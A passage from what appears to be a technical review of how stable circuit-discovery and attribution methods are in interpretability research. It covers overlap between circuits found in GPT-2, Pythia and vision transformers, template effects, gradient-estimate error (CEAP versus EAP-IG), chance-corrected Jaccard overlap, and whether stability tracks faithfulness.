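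The overlap of 0.086 is three shared edges out of 35. Part of the drop comes from size, since even a 10-edge circuit wholly inside a 28-edge one would have an overlap of only 0.357. The 16-edge circuit has an overlap of exactly 16/28 with the median circuit, so it lies inside that circuit, and changing the replacement only removed edges. Also changing from the sum to the median left at most three of those 16 edges, so the method of combining scores accounts for most of the disagreement. The circuit error is 0.20 for both selections, so it doesn't show which is better.

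Varying several settings at once in GPT-2 small produced 330 circuits that used only 464 of the 32,491 edges. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30% of the circuits, and the most frequent edge appeared in 91.5%. The settings seem to affect which edges the procedure picks from this small pool far more than they affect the pool itself.

Méloux and colleagues also tested replacing the usual corruption with random noise in the token embeddings. Stronger noise generally lowered the overlap and raised the error, but above an amplitude of 0.5 the circuits became more stable while performing poorly. They suggest starting stress tests of GPT-2 small at 0.2, because that amplitude exposes unstable edges without harming the circuit's performance much.

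### When more examples help

If circuits differ because each run uses too few prompts, using more should make them agree. The number needed depends on how close an edge's true average score is to the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.10 and an edge's score has a true average of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.2 across prompts. With 100 prompts, the average has a standard error of 0.02, so the edge falls below the cut-off in about 16% of samples. This drops to about 2% with 400 prompts and to less than 0.1% with 1,000. An edge whose true average is exactly 0.10 will fall below the cut-off about half the time with any number of prompts.

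Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, measured this effect in two vision transformers: ViT-B, a standard image classifier, and OpenCLIP, which matches images to text. They corrupted each photograph by cutting out the object and filling in the gap to look like background. Their method, Vi-CD, removes edges one at a time by direct patching, much as ACDC does, so gradient error can't explain why its circuits vary.

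For each of ten classes, they found 20 circuits, each from a different sample of images. The overlap between circuits for the same class rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 images to 128, where it was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. They then sorted edges by inclusion frequency:

- Stable edges appeared in more than 90% of the runs.
- Borderline edges appeared in 50–90%.
- Unstable edges appeared in fewer than 50%.

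The top group contained 34.5% of the edges. Most edges that start at an attention head were unstable in both models. The edges present in every run overlapped more between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, than between unrelated ones, which suggests that this stable core is not an accident of the method.

Żukowska and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping sets of edges can do the same job. That fits the evidence that many circuits can carry out one mechanism. However, the overlap was still rising at 128 images, so some of the disagreement must be due to sample size. Overlap that levelled off below 1 as images were added would be stronger evidence of redundancy. Żukowska and colleagues also note that small differences early in the pruning can compound, because each cut changes the network in which the method tests the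 next edge.

### An edge that helps on one template and hurts on another

More data can also be misleading when the prompts are a mixture. For example, in indirect object identification (IOI), the answer is the name that isn't repeated. An edge in the model might add a push of 0.4 towards whichever name came first, but only when one of the names is repeated. This helps when the answer is the first name and hurts when it is the second.

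| Sample | Average score |
|---|---|
| 50 prompts of each kind | 0 |
| 55 with the answer first, 45 with it second | +0.04 |
| 45 with the answer first, 55 with it second | −0.04 |
| Only prompts with the answer first | +0.40 |
| Only prompts with the answer second | −0.40 |

Removing the edge would change the output by 0.4 on every prompt, and its score is constant within each template. But in random samples of 100 prompts, its average score is small and changes sign from sample to sample, much like the scores Nikankin and colleagues observed. With 10,000 prompts, the average is almost always within 0.01 of zero, so the score is stable but the edge seems unimportant. Bootstrapped selection and Certified Circuits would both leave it out.

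The result also depends on how the scores are combined. Taking the median over prompts gives +0.4 for the second sample in the table and −0.4 for the third, so ten prompts of a different kind reverse the sign. Averaging the *absolute* scores gives 0.4 every time, but it would also give 0.4 for an irrelevant edge whose gradient estimates jumped at random between +0.4 and −0.4. Of these methods, only scoring each template separately distinguishes the two edges.

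Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that prompt templates make a large difference to circuits in real models. They computed a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts for one task, written in many templates, and compared every pair of circuits. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost no edges across groups. The overlap within groups rules out the possibility that single-prompt circuits are just too noisy to compare. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

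Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They informally define a task as a set of prompts that a person could handle with one algorithm, so they interpret the separate circuits as evidence that the model uses redundant algorithms. It is harder to establish that the algorithms are separate than that the edges are, for which there is good evidence, because Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges could work almost equally well on each other's prompts.

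The agreement templates also differ in where the noun that determines the next verb appears. In "The guard from the farmers", it is the second word, so the model has to carry information forward from there to choose the verb. In "The farmers that the guard", it is the last word, as in the short prompts that gave a one-edge circuit. This difference alone could produce different edges, even if the model has a single rule for agreement.

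In one example, Wu and colleagues found a circuit on one prompt that encouraged plural verbs, but patching the same edges on another prompt made the model favour singular ones. Someone editing a circuit to control a behaviour would therefore have to test the edit on templates that weren't used to find the circuit.

They also tested whether models trained to have very few non-zero weights use the same circuit for all templates, since sparse models have smaller circuits. The overlap between templates increased with sparsity, but on one of the two tasks they compared, the overlap between *different tasks* increased by a similar amount. The overlap may have increased because sparser models have fewer edges that a circuit could include.

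### Errors in the gradient estimate

The same paper introduces a scoring method called conductance-based EAP (CEAP), which corrects an error in how EAP-IG weights its gradients. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in $K$ equal steps. For one activation, let $a^k$ be its value at step $k$ and $g^k$ the slope of the output with respect to it. The scores are

$$I_{\text{EAP-IG}} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad I_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

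EAP-IG weights every slope equally, as if the activation changed by the same amount at each step, while CEAP weights each slope by how much the activation changed at that step. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, with slopes of 0.1 and 2. EAP-IG gives ½ × (0.1 + 2) = 1.05, while CEAP gives 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.29. EAP-IG overstates the effect because the output was much more sensitive to the activation in the second step, when the activation changed by only 0.1.

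Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP has a property they call additive order preservation, while EAP-IG does not. The property means that when the output is a sum of separate branches, a branch gets a larger score in absolute value than another if patching it changes the output more. CEAP has this property because, with small enough steps, its sum for a branch equals the change in the output that comes through that branch. The guarantee doesn't cover edges that interact, such as two edges that can substitute for each other.

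The stability test for CEAP used four sub-datasets of 1,000 prompts, drawn from about 10,000, and compared the resulting circuits in all six possible pairs. It was run separately for each template, with GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on the same three tasks. CEAP's average overlap was higher than EAP-IG's or about equal to it. Both methods used the same prompts and 200 steps, so neither the sample nor an overly coarse path explains the gain. The two methods' circuits were about equally faithful, so CEAP did not gain stability by choosing edges irrelevant to the task, but its circuits were also no better at reproducing the model's behaviour.

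Even a perfect estimator would leave some variation, because an edge's exact effect differs between prompts. Méloux and colleagues observed this in a revised version of their study, which compared EAP with exact patching on individual prompts in GPT-2 small. EAP's scores were generally smaller than the exact effects and had a smaller standard deviation, but they varied more relative to their average. The gradient estimate therefore adds to the relative variation already present in the exact effects.

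The gradient approximation seems to do much more harm in vision models. Żukowska and colleagues found that Vi-CD needed only about a tenth as many edges as EAP-IG for similar accuracy, and that plain EAP did little better than random pruning on ViT-B. Gradient error is probably not the only reason, because Vi-CD also retests each edge in the partly pruned network, whereas the gradient methods score all edges at once.

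### Finding the cause of an unstable score

These results suggest an order in which to investigate an unstable edge, starting with the cheapest checks.

1. **Add data.** Score the edge on several independent samples, then on samples four times as large. If prompt noise is the cause, the standard deviation of its average should fall by about half. If it falls by much less, something other than sample size is responsible.
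2. **Split by template.** Score each template separately, with the same number of prompts for each, and compare the overlap between two samples of one template with the overlap between templates. This should include edges whose overall average is close to zero, because their effects may cancel out. An edge that is stable within a template but differs between templates belongs in a circuit for that template.
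3. **Vary one setting at a time.** Keep the prompts and the number of edges fixed, so that a difference in size doesn't look like a difference in selection. If an edge appears only with one type of corruption, report its importance as relative to that corruption. If it appears only with one gradient estimator, treat it as suspect.
4. **Patch the disputed edges directly.** Use the same prompts and the same corruption as in the scoring. If the output hardly changes, the score was wrong. If it changes about as much as the score predicts, the edge is real, even if it often falls below the cut-off.

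Exact patching is practical at the last step because few edges remain unresolved. On the same prompts, testing 200 edges takes less than 1% of the forward passes needed to test every edge in GPT-2 small. The test should also include some low-scoring edges, since a gradient estimate can be too low for an important edge as well as too high for an unimportant one.

It is best to record the raw change in the output for each prompt, because faithfulness measures usually divide by how much the full model's output changes between the corrupted and clean prompts, and on some prompts that change is close to zero. Wu and colleagues describe one prompt for which a 31-edge circuit missed the ideal faithfulness of 1 by 0.267, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. When they measured the raw difference instead, prompts like this did not have especially large errors, which shows that most of the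 extreme values came from the division.

Patching one edge at a time can still miss an edge that has a substitute. Such an edge's score may be unstable because the procedure sometimes picks the substitute instead. Patching the disputed edges in pairs would reveal this. Testing all 19,900 pairs of 200 edges is feasible on a small set of prompts.

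## Whether stability tracks other measures of quality

Self-Denoising raised AUC because, within a single explanation, the edges whose scores varied were mostly ones that nobody had marked as important. This does not show that methods with steadier scores are better. A method whose scores vary more overall could still rank edges better than a steadier one if most of the variation is on unimportant edges. Testing whether stability and quality rise together across methods and models requires measuring both on the same explanations, which few researchers have done.

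### How stability became a criterion

Stability first became a criterion for explanations of single predictions, where an explanation $e(x)$ is a list of scores for the features of an input $x$. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) traces it to the idea that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's local Lipschitz estimate, from 2018, looks for the nearby input $x'$ that changes the explanation most for its distance from $x$:

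$$\hat L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon} \frac{\|e(x)-e(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}$$

The model and the explanation method stay fixed, and only the input changes. In the five-edge example from the first section, the two lists of scores are 0.59 apart, so if the inputs were 0.1 apart, the ratio of score distance to input distance would be 5.9. But the model's prediction may differ between the two inputs, and then a good explanation should change too.

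In 2019, Yeh and colleagues paired a similar measure, sensitivity, with a measure of error called infidelity:

$$\mathrm{SENS}(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le r}\|e(x')-e(x)\|, \qquad \mathrm{INFD}(x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top e(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Sensitivity measures how much the explanation changes when it is recomputed on nearby inputs. Infidelity keeps the explanation fixed, subtracts a random perturbation $I$ from the input, and compares the change predicted by the scores with the actual change in the model's output $f$. If an edge scores 0.7 and removing it lowers the output by 0.2, the squared error is 0.25. An explanation that never changes has zero sensitivity, the best possible value, so infidelity is needed to penalize constant explanations.

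Agarwal and colleagues (2022) dealt with the changing model by comparing only inputs with the same predicted class, and by dividing by how much the model's internal representation $L$ changed:

$$\mathrm{RRS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\tfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\big\|}{\max\big(\big\|\tfrac{L(x)-L(x')}{L(x)}\big\|,\ \epsilon\big)}$$

In relative representation stability, the small constant ε prevents division by zero. An explanation may change a lot without penalty if the model's processing also changed a lot. Two companion measures instead divide by the change in the input or in the model's raw outputs.

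Fel and colleagues' measures, MeGe and ReCo, keep the input and the method fixed and change the model. They train several models on different parts of the data and measure the distance δ between two models' explanations of the same input:

$$\mathrm{MeGe}=\frac{1}{1+\bar\delta_{\text{agree}}}, \qquad \mathrm{ReCo}=\max_\gamma\big[\mathrm{TPR}(\gamma)+\mathrm{TNR}(\gamma)-1\big]$$

MeGe uses the average distance between explanations from models that agree on the prediction. ReCo measures how well a distance threshold γ separates agreeing models from disagreeing ones. It uses TPR, the share of agreeing pairs whose explanations are closer than γ, and TNR, the share of disagreeing pairs whose explanations are further apart. A constant explanation gets a perfect MeGe of 1 but a ReCo of 0, because its distances are zero whether or not the models agree. ReCo is the only stability measure in this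 group that penalises explanations that stay the same when models disagree.

Re-explanation only partly fits this history, because cutting a bond's weight from 1 to 0.1 is not a small change to the input, and the model itself determines the change.

Some papers use "stability" for other quantities, and their results for those quantities don't carry over to the consistency of repeated scores. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) keeps the explanation fixed and defines its stability rate as the probability that the prediction stays the same when a few more features are added to the explanation. LIME and SHAP can highlight much the same features and still have very different stability rates. *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* (2026) defines stability as how little fidelity varies with explanation size, so a method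 with equally poor fidelity at every size would count as perfectly stable.

A stability score describes a model and an attribution method together. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) gives the example of a medical image classifier whose accuracy stays the same after fine-tuning while its attribution maps shift to other parts of the image. With only one attribution method, nobody can tell whether the model or the method caused the shift.

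### Overlap that chance would produce

Large explanations overlap more than small ones even when they are random. If each round selects a random fraction $f$ of the edges, about $f^2$ of all edges appear in both selections and $2f-f^2$ in at least one. The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore roughly

$$J_0=\frac{f^2}{2f-f^2}=\frac{f}{2-f}$$

When each explanation selects 10% of the edges, the overlap expected by chance, $J_0$, is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05. When each selects 50%, it is 0.5/1.5, or about 0.33. The correction $(J-J_0)/(1-J_0)$ rescales the observed overlap $J$ so that 0 means chance and 1 means identical selections. The table applies this correction to an observed overlap of 0.60.

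| Share of edges selected | Overlap by chance | 0.60 after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.053 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.538 | 0.13 |

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied the same baseline to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small. The study crossed seven analytic choices, including the discovery objective, the type of ablation and the metric. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Pairs of circuits had a median overlap of 0.04 and a mean overlap of 0.14. Chance overlap is 0.0031 at the median size of 200 edges, so Mahale puts the mean at about 45 times chance, but adds that beating chance at this scale is weak evidence.

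The factor of 45 is probably too high, because the circuits range from 10 edges to 10,000. About an eighth of all pairs compare two circuits of at least 5,000 edges, where chance overlap is 0.08 or more. Those pairs alone bring the average chance overlap to about 0.011, so the observed mean is at most about 13 times chance. The mixture of sizes also lowers the observed figures. Nearly a quarter of the pairs compare a 10-edge circuit with one of at least 5,000 edges, and their overlap can't exceed 0.002 even if the small circuit lies entirely within the large one.

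Mixing circuit sizes can reverse a comparison with chance. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator, such as "early layers, distributed", and counted how often two circuits' statements differed. Across all sizes, the statements differed for 73% of pairs, against 68% for random circuits of matching sizes. With size held fixed, they differed for 27% of pairs, against 42% for random circuits. Large random circuits touch every component of the model and so always produce the same statement, which made the random circuits look steadier than they were.

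A uniform random draw is also an easy baseline to beat because edges with large activation changes tend to score high in every round, regardless of their role. Shuffling scores only among edges with similar activation changes would be a harder test.

### Quality measures that disagree

Stability can't track every measure of quality if the measures contradict one another. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give their best scores to opposite explanations of the same output. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are similar to FID− and FID+, but they measure how far the output falls instead of whether the class changes.

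Suppose a model's output is 1, of which 0.8 requires either edge A or edge B and 0.2 requires edge C. Keeping only A lowers the output by 0.2, while keeping only C lowers it by 0.8, so A scores better on sufficiency. Removing A changes nothing, because B replaces it, but removing C lowers the output by 0.2, so C scores better on comprehensiveness. Both explanations contain one edge, so a difference in size does not explain why the two measures disagree.

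Azzolin and colleagues compared seven measures of faithfulness for explanations on graphs and found that they aren't interchangeable. On the synthetic dataset Motif2, the sufficiency ranking of two models, LECI and GSAT, depended on how the graph outside the explanation was altered. LECI scored higher under one method (81 to 78) and lower under another (82 to 84). These gaps are no larger than the spread between runs, so the reversal is a mild example of the problem.

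The choice matters more in circuit research. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares 1,680 circuits from four discovery methods, 14 tasks and 30 seeds. For pairs of circuits with the same method and size, it checks whether the circuit that scores better on a standard faithfulness measure (the KL divergence between the circuit's output probabilities and the full model's) also gives the full model's answer more often. On one suite of tasks, the better-scoring circuit gives that answer less often in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method. On InterpBench, a set of small transformers with known circuits, the range is 2.5% to 16%. These tests replace removed activations with ones from other prompts. When zeros are used instead, the figure for the ACDC method on InterpBench rises from 8.4% to 51.9%, about chance level.

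Errors like these limit how strongly a faithfulness score could correlate with stability. For EAP-IG, the error rate is 24%, so even if stability ranked every pair of its circuits correctly by agreement with the full model, it would disagree with KL on 24% of pairs, giving a Kendall correlation of only about 0.5. A weak correlation between stability and one faithfulness score may therefore be partly due to errors in the score.

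*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that the faithfulness of image attribution methods was weakly, and possibly negatively, related to how much they helped people in three practical settings.

### Stability and faithfulness in circuits

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) measured both stability and faithfulness in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They used their library, CircuitKIT, to run EAP-IG on six language models and two tasks, scoring whole attention heads and MLP layers. Stability is the mean Jaccard overlap between the circuits found from three samples of prompts. Faithfulness has two scores. The patching score replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, while the ablation score sets them to zero. For both scores, 1 means that the circuit fully recovers the model's behaviour.

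| Model | IOI: stability | IOI: patching | IOI: ablation | Greater-Than: stability | Greater-Than: patching | Greater-Than: ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.803 | 1.000 | 0.698 | 0.919 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.896 | 0.914 | 0.542 | 0.869 | 0.978 | 0.805 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.833 | 1.000 | 0.346 | 0.801 | 1.000 | 0.654 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.812 | 1.000 | 0.244 | 0.874 | 0.951 | 0.858 |
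| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.856 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 0.883 | 0.995 | 0.961 |
| Phi-2 | 0.879 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 1.000 | 0.907 |

Seth and colleagues don't calculate a correlation, but across the twelve cells, stability has a Spearman correlation of −0.69 with faithfulness measured by patching and +0.45 with faithfulness measured by ablation. The negative correlation deserves little weight because half of the patching scores are exactly 1.000 and the rest are close to it. The positive correlation isn't statistically significant with twelve cells, and it falls to 0.37 within each task. The cells also aren't independent, since each model appears twice.

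The stability scores have little room to vary. On IOI, the Llama circuit keeps 371 of 528 components, and two random circuits of that size would overlap by about 0.54. Correcting for this chance overlap lowers the Llama circuit's stability from 0.833 to 0.64.

The same paper compares six discovery algorithms on IOI in GPT-2 small, but it doesn't report stability for each of them, so the comparison shows only how the other quality measures relate to each other. CD-T, which splits each activation into relevant and irrelevant parts, scores 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation, yet its top 15 components include none of the heads that earlier research identified. EAP-GP, a variant of EAP-IG, recovers two-thirds of those heads but scores only 0.22 on ablation. The ablation scores and the known heads rank these two methods in opposite orders, so no stability measure could agree with both.

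Seth and colleagues also used importance scores to decide which 30% of a Llama model to prune. Across ten scoring methods, the methods with higher patching faithfulness tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy on a reading task (ρ = −0.78). They caution that this result comes from one model and one task, and leave open whether circuits that are stable across samples also lead to more reliable interventions.

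Stability can also rise without any gain in faithfulness, as it did with Wu and colleagues' CEAP. Low stability is just as hard to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits had different edges but functioned in much the same way, whereas Mahale found that the IOI circuits were functionally unrelated too, with a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of only 0.015. The results may differ because Mahale changed not just the prompts but also the metric and the type of ablation, which can change what counts as the behaviour.

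### Planted circuits and marked edges

Researchers can avoid many of the problems with faithfulness scores by testing on models whose circuits are known. Tracr compiles programs into small transformers, and InterpBench trains small transformers to follow a planted circuit, so researchers can count correct and incorrect edges directly.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports such counts for three discovery methods on 16 InterpBench cases, with three trials per case that differ in random seed and sampled prompts. In 11 of the 16 cases, the number of errors was identical in all three trials for every method. The circuits still contained errors:

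| Method | Extra edges per case | Missed edges per case |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso (linear version) | 0.44 | 1.90 |
| EAP-IG | 0.54 | 1.65 |

For plain EAP, the third method, missed edges made up 72% of the errors.

The number of errors varied so little between trials that most of the missed edges were probably missing every time. A recurrence filter couldn't have recovered them, because it can only remove edges. With so little variation, there is also almost nothing to correlate with accuracy. But an identical error count doesn't prove that the circuits were identical, since one wrong edge could replace another. A more informative experiment would compare how often each edge is included with whether it belongs to the planted circuit.

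On graph benchmarks with marked edges, a direct correlation is harder to find. Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, come close by scoring explanations on fidelity, on their match to known motifs and on stability. But their stability score for a candidate explanation $G'$ is

$$\sum_i R_i\;\mathrm{sim}(G', E_i)$$

where $E_i$ is the explanation of a slightly altered graph, sim is its similarity to $G'$, and $R_i$ is a weighted sum of the fidelity and motif match of $E_i$. If the similarity is 0.8, an altered graph adds 0.72 to the stability score when $R_i$ is 0.9 but only 0.24 when it is 0.3, although the agreement is the same. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that the score is a composition of the other two, so any correlation with them is partly built in.

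Their method produced more stable explanations than SubgraphX, an established search method, on both MUTAG and BA-2Motif. Its fidelity was also higher at every explanation size on MUTAG, but only at the larger sizes on BA-2Motif. Stability and fidelity can therefore improve together, at least for one method on one dataset.

On graphs, fidelity is also a poor substitute for comparing explanations with marked edges. *QGShap* (2025) notes that fidelity can stay high when an explainer gives the top score to the wrong nodes, so the paper also reports the Jaccard overlap with the marked nodes.

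Explanation size can create a spurious correlation between stability and faithfulness. A denser explanation keeps the input closer to the training data, which improves its FID−, and it also overlaps more by chance with repeated explanations of the same input. Comparing methods whose explanations differ in density can therefore make stable explanations look more faithful, even if the methods choose edges at random.

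Stability scores need a random baseline just as much as the faithfulness scores for which Christiansen and colleagues used one. On MUTAG, explanations from the self-interpretable model ProtGNN had a perfect unfaithfulness score of 0.00, but so did random subgraphs.

### Stability gained by blurring

Averaging an explanation over nearby inputs makes it steadier, and sometimes more accurate, because random errors cancel. It can also shrink a real difference between inputs. Suppose a model uses bond A when a quantity $x$ is positive and bond B when it is negative. At $x = 0.1$ the correct scores are 1 for A and 0 for B, and at $x = -0.1$ the scores are reversed. Averaging over all inputs within 0.5 of each point gives A 0.6 and B 0.4 at the first point, and A 0.4 and B 0.6 at the second. The change between the two points is a fifth as large, but at each point 40% of the importance goes to a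 bond that the model doesn't use there.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit for rounds that retrain the model. When features are correlated and equally good models can rank them differently, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once. If two bonds nearly always occur together, one seed may produce a model that relies on the first, and another seed may produce one that relies on the second. A faithful ranking then changes with the seed. Averaging over many models makes the ranking stable but leaves the two bonds tied.

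The theorem covers single rankings, so it does not apply to a method that reports an interval for each score. It also suggests that the relation between stability and faithfulness depends on the data. Both can be high when the relevant edges are distinct, but when the edges are nearly interchangeable, a method that ranks them in the same order for every seed must be wrong about some of the models.

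### Predicting quality on new explanations

Stability is useful in practice if a threshold chosen on old explanations also identifies the bad ones among new explanations without marked edges. A correlation over finished experiments doesn't establish this.

The closest test uses tabular features instead of edges. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) trained a system to reject poor explanations and compared it with simpler rules, including one based only on stability. They explained a linear classifier with KernelSHAP, which estimates feature importance from random samples, and defined stability as the average correlation between the scores from ten runs. They set the rejection threshold on training explanations and applied it to unseen ones, over ten random splits.

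On a dataset for distinguishing sleep from wakefulness, stability alone separated good explanations from bad with an AUROC of 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Faithfulness alone reached 0.67, and the full system reached 0.77.

Even 0.57 flatters stability, because the quality labels partly contain it. An explanation counted as good only if it was faithful, stable and plausible, and the least stable 10% failed automatically. On this dataset 60% of the explanations were bad, so those automatic failures made up a sixth of the bad ones. A stability score that identified exactly that sixth and knew nothing about the rest would reach

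$$\frac{1}{6}\times 1+\frac{5}{6}\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 0.58$$

In these data, stability predicted little of the label beyond its own contribution to it. Faithfulness, which is also part of the label, predicted more beyond its own contribution.

*Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) found no significant relation between a classifier's accuracy and the stability of its feature importance for any classification method it tested. Explanations of an accurate model may therefore still need to be repeated to check their stability, but this finding doesn't show whether stable explanations are faithful.

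Nobody seems to have run an equivalent held-out test on graph edges or circuits, although an obscure one may exist. InterpBench would suit such a test well. One could choose a cut-off for inclusion frequency on half of its planted circuits, apply it to the other half, and check whether frequency predicts correct edges better than the average score from the same rounds does. Without the comparison to average score, a good result might mean only that high-scoring edges are more often correct and more often selected.
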